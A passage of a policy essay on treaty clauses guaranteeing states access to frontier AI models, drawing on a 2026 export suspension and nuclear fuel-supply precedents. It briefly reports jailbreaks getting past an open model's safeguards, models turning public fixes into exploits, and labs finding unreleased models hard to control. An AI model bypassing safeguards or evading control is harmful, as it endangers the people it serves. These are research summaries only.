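Only the home government, of the three, can promise not to issue an order like June's, so a guarantee it hasn't signed leaves other states exposed to one. But its promise may not last. The Biden administration issued a rule on exports of AI chips and model weights in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced its repeal that May. The June directive came ten days after an executive order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models. A promise written into legislation would be harder to reverse than one made by officials,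 but a later Congress could still repeal it.

A treaty gives other governments an interest in keeping the promise, but few of them could supply access themselves because few have a frontier provider. Treaties also tend to include security exceptions. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, for example, lets members take measures they consider necessary for their essential security interests in certain circumstances, and the provider's government would surely ask for a similar exception here. The negotiators would have to decide who judges whether a security claim is genuine. If the provider's government is the sole judge, the treaty protects the recipient against little more than commercial disputes.

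The risk to its reputation is supposed to deter a government from cutting off access. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* argues that the order wrecked the administration's plan to spread American AI abroad, and fear of lost sales may well have shortened the suspension. But the immediate diplomatic reaction was mild, and the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica in late June while the controls were still in force. The slower reaction may matter more to anyone who wants states to forgo frontier development, because each suspension leads states to demand more in return. RUSI reports that a group of British companies, including BAE Systems, has announced a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", and thinks the cut-off encourages such projects.

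Releasing the recipient from its promise not to develop frontier models is the only remedy the recipient can use without anyone's permission, but it works slowly. A state that has built no frontier models for five years can't build one during an 18-day outage. The release is a useful threat against a cut-off that lasts for years, but the agreement needs other clauses for short interruptions.

### Would better clauses have helped in June?

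To guarantee a state's access, the home government would need to exempt it from export controls, and the provider would need to give it separate accounts or servers. The exemption would be a standing licence for named recipients that later orders could not override. An exempt state would still have lost Fable 5 on 12 June, because Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart. Separate accounts or servers would let the provider keep serving that state while cutting off others. Hosting the model locally would not have been enough without the exemption, since the order covered foreign users wherever they were.

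Anthropic may be better able to separate its users by nationality next time. HSF Kramer notes that during the suspension, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. Separating users this way would help an exempt recipient but hurt everyone else abroad. In June, American customers lost the models too and wanted them back. If Commerce can cut off only foreigners, it will face less pressure at home to relent.

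Notice is harder to get, because no government facing a serious cyber threat will wait 30 days, and it probably shouldn't. Rasser proposes a US law that a treaty could borrow from. Officials would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim and could then issue a temporary order, which would lapse unless they produced a written, independently validated finding within 30 days. The remedy would have to match the danger, with a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak and a shutdown only for acute threats. The 30-day deadline would have made no difference in June, because the suspension lasted well under 30 days. Matching the remedy to the danger could have prevented most of the harm, since Anthropic eventually fixed the problem with a new filter and, by its own account of the risk, could have done so with the model running.

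A wind-down period would keep service going while users moved elsewhere, but the home government would object to leaving a suspect model on. A contract could instead require the provider to send all of a recipient's traffic to the best model still permitted, at that model's price. Anthropic's older models never stopped working, and Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to one of them, Opus 4.8. With such a clause, a tax office's software would have kept running through June, perhaps a little less well. Cyber defenders who needed Mythos 5 would have benefited less. The clause costs the provider very little, and every recipient should ask for it.

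Microsoft has set a precedent for a duty to litigate. After the US tariffs of April 2025, it published European Digital Commitments, which included a promise to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. In June Anthropic negotiated instead, and HSF Kramer suggests that cooperation may get faster results than a lawsuit. Eighteen days is quick by the standards of federal courts, and a company obliged to sue immediately might have waited longer. But a provider that negotiates may settle for what it needs itself, leaving foreign customers without access. American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, while access for foreign partners was left to further talks. A sensible clause would give the provider a few weeks to negotiate, require it to seek the same terms for the recipient as for customers at home, and oblige it to sue if negotiation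 failed.

The hypothetical state of 10 million people, which pays $900,000 a day for a daily gain of $1.2 million, illustrates how much compensation would be fair. If it has paid in advance for reserved capacity, an 18-day suspension costs it $21.6 million, about a fifth of its net benefit for the year. A refund of the fees returns $16.2 million and leaves a loss of at least $5.4 million.

The provider could fairly owe the refund, since it has delivered nothing. The provider's government should pay the rest of the compensation, because it made the decision and its public gets the security benefit. It should pay even when the stop was justified, so that the parties don't have to argue over secret evidence. Officials would keep their emergency power but have a reason to use it briefly. A recipient should lose these protections if an independent panel has found that it broke its promise not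 to develop its own frontier models.

Buying from several suppliers partly worked in June. The EU lost its offer of Mythos but still had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's model for the same kind of work. Buying the same model from a second seller did not help, because Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC reported. The suppliers have to be different developers, and two American ones may not be enough. In the same month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at Washington's request, and the September request over British testing covered both OpenAI and Anthropic. A state that wants protection from Washington needs a non-American model in reserve, or an open-weight model that it already knows how to run.

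### Weights in escrow

The most ambitious protection is to place the model's weights in escrow. An independent agent would hold a copy and hand it over if the provider stopped the service without good cause. Software buyers sometimes make the same arrangement for source code, in case a supplier goes bankrupt.

Escrow would have been difficult in June. Fable 5 was three days old, so the escrow agent would have needed a copy almost from launch. If the agent was in the United States, the Commerce Department could have forbidden the handover. If it was abroad, the deposit would have been an export, and Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. The recipient would also have needed enough chips and engineers to run the model, and Fable 5 might well have been available again before the recipient had it working.

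Escrow also conflicts with O'Keefe's condition that benefits must be robust to defection, because nobody can recall weights once the agent has released them. Unlike nuclear fuel from a reserve, which gets used up, weights can be copied and run for as long as the holder has chips. A state that meant to defect could provoke a dispute, collect the weights and start its own programme from a frontier model. It would also escape many of the safeguards. Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5 partly in the filters that run alongside the model, and whoever holds the weights can leave those filters off. The escrow agent would in effect be storing something close to Mythos 5, the model that worried Washington most.

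Depositing an older model would reduce the danger, but it would also remove most of the benefit. If open-weight models stay about four months behind the closed frontier, a deposited model much older than that would be no better than one the recipient could download for free. The provider's government is unlikely to release anything newer.

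## Have states given up their own production for guaranteed supply before?

At least one state, the United Arab Emirates, has given up production by treaty. In 2009 it promised the United States that it would not enrich uranium, and chose to rely on foreign suppliers for its reactor fuel. Very few states have done the same. Nuclear fuel is nevertheless the closest tested precedent for an access guarantee, because suppliers have spent decades trying to persuade states to buy a sensitive product instead of learning to make it.

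### Enrichment and Article IV

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and most power reactors need 3% to 5%. An enrichment plant raises the share by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to around 90%, which is suitable for a bomb. Uranium at 20% has already had most of the enrichment it needs to reach that level, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons. Centrifuges also fit into small or buried sites that inspectors may never find. Suppliers will therefore sell reactors and fuel to states whose enrichment plants they would oppose. They are similarly wary of reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel.

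Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), all members except five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination, and commits members to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge. Governments have argued for years about whether that right includes enrichment, which the article doesn't mention. The treaty doesn't ban enrichment, and in practice a member may enrich under international inspection. Anyone who wants a state to forgo enrichment therefore has to offer more than the NPT already promises.

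### Fuel reserves that ask for nothing in return

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, offers states insurance against losing their fuel supply. It owns a bank of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, enough for about one full core of a 1,000-megawatt reactor. The IAEA says such a core can power a large city for three years. Donors, including the United States, the European Union and the UAE, pledged $150 million, which the IAEA estimates is enough to set up the bank and run it until 2036.

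According to the IAEA, a state can draw on the agency's low-enriched uranium bank only if exceptional circumstances have disrupted its supply and it cannot get fuel from the market, another government or any other source. The state also needs an inspection agreement in good standing and has to pay the market price. The bank opened in December 2019, and the host plant says nobody has asked for the fuel since, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*.

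Russia keeps a reserve of about 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk in Siberia, at its own expense, under a 2010 agreement with the IAEA. The agency's head can request a delivery for a member state that has lost its supply for political reasons, and the buyer pays the market price. The American Assured Fuel Supply holds about 230 tonnes, which the US Energy Department made by diluting surplus weapons uranium. The US government decides who receives it, so it offers little protection to a country in a dispute with the United States. Neither reserve appears to have made an emergency delivery abroad.

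A reserve, like fire insurance, can be worth having even if it is never used. But the lack of customers suggests that the ordinary market already provides most of the security that states want. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, notes that most states have found it cheaper to buy enriched uranium than to produce it.

Countries don't have to give up their own production to use the IAEA bank, either. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that helped pay for it, says the bank does not limit any country's right to build its own fuel plants. An NTI vice president said only that he hoped it would give countries "the confidence to decide against" an expensive enrichment programme of their own.

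### Why most states would not sign the right away

In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that nuclear exporters guarantee fuel to states that renounced enrichment and reprocessing, and refuse to sell the technology for either to any state that did not already have a working plant. Many non-nuclear states, which had already accepted an unequal bargain over the weapons themselves, objected that this would permanently divide NPT members into producers and customers. Saudi Arabia still makes this objection, according to J Street's *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement*, and Iran has long refused restrictions that other non-nuclear states do not face.

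States also had practical reasons to keep the right to enrich uranium. They lost nothing by holding it, and it might be valuable later. The Saudi energy minister said in 2023 that the kingdom wanted the whole fuel cycle, partly for export. Some governments also value enrichment because it would bring them closer to a bomb. The Saudi crown prince said in 2018 that his country would follow "as soon as possible" if Iran built one. A fuel guarantee can't compensate a state for giving up that possibility, because it only provides fuel for electricity.

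States could also get reactors without American help. J Street points out that Turkey and Egypt pursued their nuclear programmes with Russian support. The United States has 26 nuclear cooperation agreements in place. Menton counts two, with the UAE and Taiwan, that meet what American officials call the "gold standard", which bans enrichment and reprocessing and requires the state to accept the Additional Protocol, giving IAEA inspectors wider access.

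### What the UAE gave and got

The UAE announced in 2008 that it would rely on foreign fuel. Article 7 of its agreement with the United States, reproduced in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009), made this policy a legal duty not to enrich or reprocess on its territory. No American partner had accepted such a duty before. The UAE gave up an option it hadn't planned to use, as most recipient states would with frontier AI. In return it got 30 years of access to American nuclear trade. It now has four working reactors, which a South Korean company built with some American components.

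The American promise to supply fuel is much weaker than the Emirati promise not to make it. The United States "shall endeavor" to take whatever steps are "necessary and feasible" to ensure a reliable supply. If one side materially violates any of six listed articles, which include the enrichment ban but not the fuel promise, the other may stop cooperating, reclaim what it supplied and end the agreement on 90 days' notice. The ban also continues after the agreement ends, for as long as any material or equipment covered by the agreement remains in the country and is usable. If American fuel stopped arriving, the agreement's terms would still forbid the UAE to enrich uranium.

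The UAE could accept an agreement without a release clause because it could buy fuel elsewhere. A state receiving AI access would have far fewer suppliers to choose from, so it should insist on such a clause.

Two smaller provisions are worth copying. A party that reclaims equipment must pay its fair market value. Before punishing a violation, a party must consider whether it was deliberate and should try to allow time to correct an honest mistake. An AI treaty will need something similar in case a university laboratory runs a training job over the limit without telling its government.

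### Saudi Arabia tests the equal-terms clause

The UAE also negotiated a confirmation from the United States that its terms would be "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those given to any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If a neighbour gets better terms, the UAE can seek to renegotiate, as CNN reported in July 2026. But Article 14 requires both parties to agree to any amendment, so the UAE has a strong claim to new talks but no guarantee of better terms.

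The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran raised an early concern about the clause because it accepted limited Iranian enrichment. The Times of Israel's *UAE to US lawmaker* reports that Congressman Ed Royce said the Emirati ambassador had told him America's friends would now want the right to enrich too. The embassy replied that its government had not formally changed its position. The clause probably didn't apply, since Iran had no cooperation agreement with the United States.

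The U.S.-Saudi nuclear cooperation agreement is a good test of whether states will give up their own production for guaranteed supply. The two energy ministers signed it on 20 and 22 July 2026, according to *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026). It does not commit Saudi Arabia to forgo uranium enrichment or adopt the Additional Protocol. The two governments will study enrichment for two years. They may then agree in writing to allow it up to 5%, and up to 20% after another study. Davenport cites a Wall Street Journal report that if the first study comes out against enrichment, Saudi Arabia may pursue it alone or with another partner after ten years.

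On 23 July, President Trump made approval depend on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, though the agreement's text contains no such condition. The administration sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August for a 90-day review, and blocking it would take a veto-proof majority. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on 3 December, says it will probably take effect later that month, although Democrats, who won both chambers in November, could make it difficult to carry out.

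It is unclear whether the UAE has used its clause. Hacohen and Nachtigal (2026) wrote in *Trump in Trouble*, a Hebrew news report of 26 July, that Abu Dhabi was invoking it and demanding the Saudi terms. But in September both Menton and the Arms Control Association still described reopening the agreement as an option for the UAE, so the July report needs confirmation.

If the UAE invokes the clause, Washington can reply that Saudi Arabia has not yet received anything better, because a study is not a right to enrich. It could add that Saudi Arabia accepted a commercial burden by agreeing to work with a list of approved suppliers that favours American companies. The UAE can't easily assess either argument because the Saudi deal comes with two confidential side letters. An equal-terms clause in an AI treaty would have the same weakness unless the home government had to disclose its other deals.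 Most of the access deals signed so far keep important terms private.

The remedy is also awkward because the UAE would regain equality by loosening its own ban, so one concession to Saudi Arabia could open the way to enrichment in both countries. An AI treaty could avoid some of this by treating access to better models separately from permission to train them. Every recipient should get a newer model if a neighbour does. If a neighbour is allowed to train frontier models, the others have a fair complaint, but offering them money or extra capacity would be safer than releasing them all from their commitments.

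### What carries over to AI

A tax office can use an AI model that its government could not train, just as a reactor can run on fuel that its owner can't make. The UAE case shows that a state will agree not to produce its own supply when it has no near-term plan to do so and gets something it wants in return. Turkey and Egypt show that a buyer can turn to a rival supplier. A state that dislikes American conditions on AI could do the same, probably with a Chinese company.

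The main difference is how much time a state has after its supplier cuts it off. A reactor with fuel in its core keeps running for many months, which gives diplomats a chance to settle the dispute. In June 2026 Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the American order, and its foreign customers had no reserve to use. The $150 million behind the IAEA bank would pay for about five and a half months of AI use by the hypothetical state of 10 million people, but that state could not stockpile inference. It would need working chips, a current model and permission to run both when it was cut off.

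Low-enriched uranium is also close to a standard product. The stock in Kazakhstan suits the most common type of reactor, and uranium delivered in 2019 is just as good today. GPT-2, the leading language model of 2019, often became incoherent within a page. Companies now replace their best models every few months, so a promise to supply a named model loses value even if the provider keeps it.

Losing access to AI would also do wider damage than losing reactor fuel. Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, and a country that loses a reactor can usually burn more gas. A state that used AI throughout its hospitals, courts and schools would have to find many substitutes at once. This makes access to AI a stronger incentive than reactor fuel, but also makes a weak promise like the one in the UAE agreement harder to accept.

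### Is non-proliferation the wrong model?

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is misleading. It describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which must control something nobody else can get, such as plutonium or enriched uranium. It says chips are a poor basis for a cartel because they can be smuggled, rivals will learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number required. The commentary adds that a single old bomb transforms a state's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance, so there is no obvious threshold to enforce. It recommends building instead on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

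This is a good argument against trying to keep AI away from unwilling states. An access guarantee requires less, because the recipient agrees not to develop its own models and gets to use the provider's. The provider also controls the running service, which a customer can't smuggle, as users found when they lost access to Fable 5 in June. The commentary's point about substitutes is harder to answer, because a recipient has little reason to give up much for frontier access if open-weight models stay only a few months behind.

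The lack of a clear line between permitted and prohibited AI development is a problem. Uranium enrichment is also a continuous scale, and negotiators settled on 5% and 20% partly by convention, but those thresholds have kept their meaning for decades. A fixed limit on training compute would allow more capable models each year as algorithms improve, and the draft treaties by Forethought and MIRI differ by a factor of a thousand on where to set it.

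Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, and a co-author accept that AI has no obvious "weapons-grade" equivalent, but they suggest keeping the non-proliferation model and aiming it at dangerous capabilities. Under "if-then commitments", development continues unless a test finds a capability that the parties have agreed in advance to treat as a trigger. A recipient would then give up a narrower range of AI models and need less compensation. But these tests examine models that have already been trained, whereas inspectors can count chips before training. Hatz and the co-author also concede that verifying the safety of advanced AI is currently very difficult.

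In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) defend the bargain with a mathematical model of a technology race. The leader shares some discoveries, and the laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous ones. In their model, sharing can work where regular payments fail. A laggard that receives only money falls further behind until it can no longer threaten to rejoin the race, and then the leader has no reason to keep paying. Both sides foresee this, so they never reach a deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough that its threat to rejoin remains credible, so the leader keeps its word.

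An access guarantee looks more like the payments. Using a model through an API teaches a state little about training one, so the state's bargaining power would shrink every year it kept its promise. Training its engineers or sharing research would slow the decline but would also make cheating easier, which O'Keefe wants to avoid in *Chips for Peace*. A provider that refuses to share knowledge for this reason should expect the recipient to ask for something else instead, such as payment in advance or a larger penalty if the provider stops the service.

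## How far behind the frontier may the guaranteed model be?

An AI contract has to specify which model the recipient gets, whereas a fuel contract can just name a grade of uranium. "The best model" is ambiguous because an AI company usually has three candidates: the best model running inside the company, the best one it has given to selected customers, and the best one on general sale.

In 2026, selected customers got new models from days to about two months before everyone else. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but offered it only through Project Glasswing, according to *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026). The company's first comparable model on general sale, Fable 5, came 63 days later. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).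 OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 in June, and Epoch AI gives 9 July as the release date, so the selected customers apparently got it at least nine days early.

Outsiders can't tell how far the public frontier trails the companies' unreleased models, because those models have no public scores. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reported on 7 November that a research system had proved a quantum conjecture from 2008 using an unreleased Anthropic model. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 two days later, and it may have been the same model. Later that month, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had much stronger models in-house and had found them hard to control in tests.

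A promise of the provider's best internal model would be close to worthless, because the recipient couldn't check it and the provider might think the model unsafe to hand over. The best model on general sale is easy to identify, but promising it gives the recipient only what every customer can buy, plus some protection against exclusion. The recipient would do better to bargain for access to a new model on the day its first outside customers get it.

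The contract has to name both the model and the version, because versions of the same model can differ in what they refuse to do. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but organisations have to apply for Mythos, which is less restricted. A state with Fable 5.2 is zero months behind the frontier, yet the model may refuse work that its cyber defenders need done.

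### Months and points

The guaranteed model's lag can be measured in months, as the time since the frontier first reached its level, or in points, as the difference between its score and the frontier's today. One can be small while the other is large. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used, and the best closed model had already reached 60.

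The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so:

**lag in points ≈ 14 × lag in months ÷ 12**

At the long-run average rate, a six-month lag is therefore about 7 points, but recent progress has been faster. The best public model on 3 June 2026 was GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161.7. Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, so a recipient with a six-month lag at the start of December would have been about 12 points behind.

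The frontier advances unevenly. It rose by only 0.3 points in the two months after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, then by almost 5 points in the next 65 days. The scores are also uncertain, with Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 running from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of average progress. Epoch AI also revises scores after publishing them. A scoring change moved GPT-5.5 Pro from 159.4 in the May data to 161.7 in the September data, a difference equal to two months of average progress. A clause that uses points has to specify who calculates them, from which data, and on what date.

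A single score can also hide how well a model does the work a particular recipient cares about. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra first topped the index with 166. It set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. A state that mostly wants to modernise its old tax software should write the software engineering score into the contract.

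The contract must also define the frontier as either the provider's own best model or the best model from any provider. Google's newest model in early September, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 157, about the same as Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July. A promise of "the provider's best model" from Google that month would have given a state no meaningful capability advantage over using Kimi K3, even with same-day delivery.

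### The free model sets the floor

A guaranteed model gives a state no extra capability if it is no better than free open-weight models, so the longest lag worth accepting depends on how far those models trail the frontier. Estimates of that gap vary.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, dated 3 December. It used an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and counted back to the day a public closed model first reached each open model's score. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and the gap had grown by a day every day since. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. A state that can't or won't run Chinese models therefore has a much weaker open model to fall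 back on, and more to gain from a guarantee.

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month gap for January to May 2026 rests on a lenient test. An open model counts as having caught up with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. If the open model must have the higher score, the gap is six months, which fits better with the 8-point difference that Epoch AI found.

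Government testers have reached similar figures. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in cyber skills to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, put the cyber gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cyber version of the ECI and found no such narrowing by October for the newer GLM-5.3.

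These numbers may make the free models look better than they are. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. It also gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, and Mantell and Stewart report that the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) are more positive in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, where they consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that bring in Anthropic's revenue. A recipient should test the free models on its own casework before it negotiates.

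With a fixed lag, the recipient can lose its advantage over free models even if everyone keeps to the agreement. If free models trail the frontier by four months and the guaranteed model trails by three, the recipient is one month ahead of the free option, or about 1.2 points. If the free models' lag then shrinks to three months, that advantage disappears. If the guaranteed model had no lag, the same change would reduce the recipient's advantage from four months to three.

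The gap can also widen. Chinese models, which include most of the leading open-weight ones, have trailed American models by seven months on average since 2023, but Epoch AI has measured gaps of four to fourteen months. No one can forecast the gap over a ten-year treaty, so it would be better to let the guaranteed model's permitted lag change with the gap than to fix it at today's figure.

### Who needs the newest model?

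Cyber defence benefits most from a guaranteed model that is better than the free ones, which attackers already have. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an experiment on Firefox, whose developers publish security fixes before the updates reach users. GLM-5.3, a free model, used the published fixes to develop attacks that compromised six recent releases, with about $1,000 of computing. Defenders whose guaranteed model is only as good as GLM-5.3 have no lead over attackers who use it this way.

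*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that members of Glasswing used their early access to Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Models with similar skills reached everyone else within about five months. On that timetable, a recipient loses about a fifth of its head start for each month its model lags the frontier, and all of it at five months.

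Research also benefits, though less predictably. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, before their release, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. If scientists receive such a model three months late, others will already have published some of the easier new results. This matters a great deal to the scientists but less to their country, because the published results are available there either way.

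In a competitive industry, a software firm that always uses last quarter's model could lose contracts to foreign competitors with newer ones, even if the older model is excellent. A hotel that uses a model to answer booking queries won't notice the lag, so the harm is probably concentrated in firms whose work is hard enough for the difference to show.

Schools need the newest model least. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but matters for difficult, complex or long tasks. Most lesson planning isn't that kind of work. A ministry of education might even prefer an older model that its teachers already understand, as long as the free model isn't better.

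A single lag for the whole country would therefore be wasteful. The recipient should ask for immediate access for a few hundred vetted cyber defenders and a short lag for researchers and firms, and it can accept a longer lag for classrooms.

### Why a provider would rather wait

Misuse is the most serious reason for delay. Every extra government with access to a new model adds staff who might leak or steal it. Fasano and colleagues say Anthropic released Mythos Preview in stages to give defenders a head start, and the list of vulnerabilities found suggests the delay did some good.

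This reason holds only until anyone can download a model with the same abilities, because withholding the guaranteed one then protects nobody. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, so a criminal turned away by Anthropic can use that model instead. Early access is worth most to the recipient in the same months that withholding it does most for security, and both advantages end when the free models catch up. This is the main conflict in any clause on lag, and no wording can remove it, though vetting the recipient's users reduces it.

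Some open-weight developers are now more careful, which may keep the gap in cyber capabilities wider than the gap in general capabilities. Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.3, held back the model's weights for two weeks of safety testing with selected security partners (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

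Google's partners had Gemini 4 Argon for 13 days before the public did, and that delay is also a rough guide to how long a review takes. A provider could reasonably ask for 30 days to check a model, but one that asks for six months probably has another motive.

The other motive for delay may be commercial. A company can sell early access at a premium or give it to favoured customers, and its home government may want domestic firms to have the new model first. These interests are legitimate, but they are much weaker grounds for delay than the risk of misuse. A recipient that has given up its own frontier programme could fairly refuse to accept a delay on these grounds.

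### Four clauses and how they would have worked

A treaty could limit the lag in at least four ways:

- The provider shall offer the recipient each model on the day it goes on general sale.
- The guaranteed model shall be at least as capable as the best model the provider supplied to any outside customer 90 days earlier.
- The guaranteed model shall score within 7 points of the highest-scoring public model on the ECI.
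- The provider shall offer the recipient each model no later than it offers that model to any civilian agency of its home government.

Same-day release requires almost nothing extra from the provider, because it is already selling the model abroad that day. But the provider decides what goes on general sale. Mythos 5.2 has never been on general sale, so the clause would not cover it, and a company could comply for years while keeping its best models for selected customers.

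The 90-day limit is easy to check, and it starts when the first outside customer gets access, so a developer can't evade it by releasing a model selectively. But 90 days is too long. On 3 December the limit would have allowed Anthropic to serve Fable 5.1, which was then 93 days old, and by Raschka's measure Kimi K3.1 Pro was just as good. By that measure, the recipient would have given up frontier development for a model no better than one it could download. A 30-day limit would have entitled the recipient to something newer, and to Fable 5.2 from 9 December.

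A limit in points tightens when progress speeds up, which is when the recipient most needs it. But the age of the models it allows can vary widely. In early October 2025 a provider could have met the 7-point limit with Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 190 days old. In November 2026 Fable 5.2's score of 174 would have ruled out Fable 5.1, at 166, when it was 69 days old. The provider would also have good grounds to dispute a breach of a point or two, given how much the scores move. For cyber skills the data can be thinner still. CAISI had to estimate Kimi K3's ability from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

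Guaranteeing the recipient the same models as the home government's civilian agencies has a political advantage, because a government that lets its agencies fall behind hurts itself. The US agencies' agreement with OpenAI already names GPT-6 Astra, which provides a benchmark. But agencies can be slow to buy, and if they wait a year for security approval of a new model, the recipient could have to wait too. The clause should therefore count from the day the provider offers the model to an agency, as the wording above does. Even then, it would not cover anything supplied only to the military or the intelligence services.

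Combining these options would work better than using any one alone. The provider would offer the recipient each model within 30 days of supplying it to any outside customer, and no later than it offers the model to its own government's civilian agencies. If an agreed tester found that an open-weight model matched the guaranteed one on the recipient's chosen tasks, the provider would have to supply a better model within two weeks, or the recipient could suspend its payments.

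The provider would want an exception for a model that is dangerous in one area. It could have up to 60 more days to deliver the unfiltered version if it delivers the filtered one on time. Sixty days is close to the lead that Glasswing members had over ordinary customers in the spring. A longer delay would start to use up most of the time before a free model arrives.

### Is it really the same model?

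A recipient could have a good clause on paper and still receive something weaker. Most crudely, the provider could serve an older model under the new one's name. It could also keep the same weights but give the model less time to reason before it replies. Epoch AI's data list GPT-5.5 at both "low" and "xhigh" settings, and a buyer who simply pays for "GPT-5.5" may not know which setting it is getting. Filters could also weaken the service, because they can pass a request to a different model.

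This need not involve bad faith. A June 2026 newsletter, *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second*, ran an item headed "Claude Fable 5 no longer silently degrades", which implies that for a time users got weaker answers without being told. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* says the filters added after the June suspension can also catch ordinary debugging. It cites an outside benchmark on which the restored service scored about 10 points lower than in June. This is only one test, reported by a minor outlet, but a recipient could run the same kind of test itself.

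The simplest method is a paired comparison. The recipient writes a private set of tasks and sends them both through its guaranteed service and through an ordinary commercial account in the provider's home country, on the same day and at the same settings. AI models give different answers to the same question, so a handful of tasks proves nothing. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference, the number of tasks needed on each side is roughly:

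**n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of tasks that the two services solve. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% takes about 350 tasks per service, and detecting a fall from 70% to 65% takes about 1,400. If each task uses 50,000 tokens, all charged at Fable 5.2's output price of $40 per million, the larger test costs about $5,600. That is less than 1% of what the hypothetical state of 10 million people spends on AI in a day, so the state could afford to run the test every week.

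The provider must not be able to recognise the test. The tasks should look like normal office work, arrive from normal accounts at normal times, and change regularly, since a task is no longer secret once it has passed through the provider's servers. The comparison also fails if the provider weakens the model for everyone, so the recipient should keep its scores from the first week of each new model and compare later scores with those too.

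For unfiltered models, there may be no ordinary account to compare with. In that case, an auditor trusted by both sides could visit the provider and check a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights file that changes if the file does. Matching fingerprints would show that the recipient and the provider's own government are using the same weights. They would not cover reasoning time or filters, so the contract should also require the provider to label each reply with the model and setting that produced it. With those records and a paired test, a provider would find it hard to hide any weakening large enough to matter. A loss of one or two percentage points would probably go undetected, and the recipient should expect to accept that.

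### If nobody is developing new models

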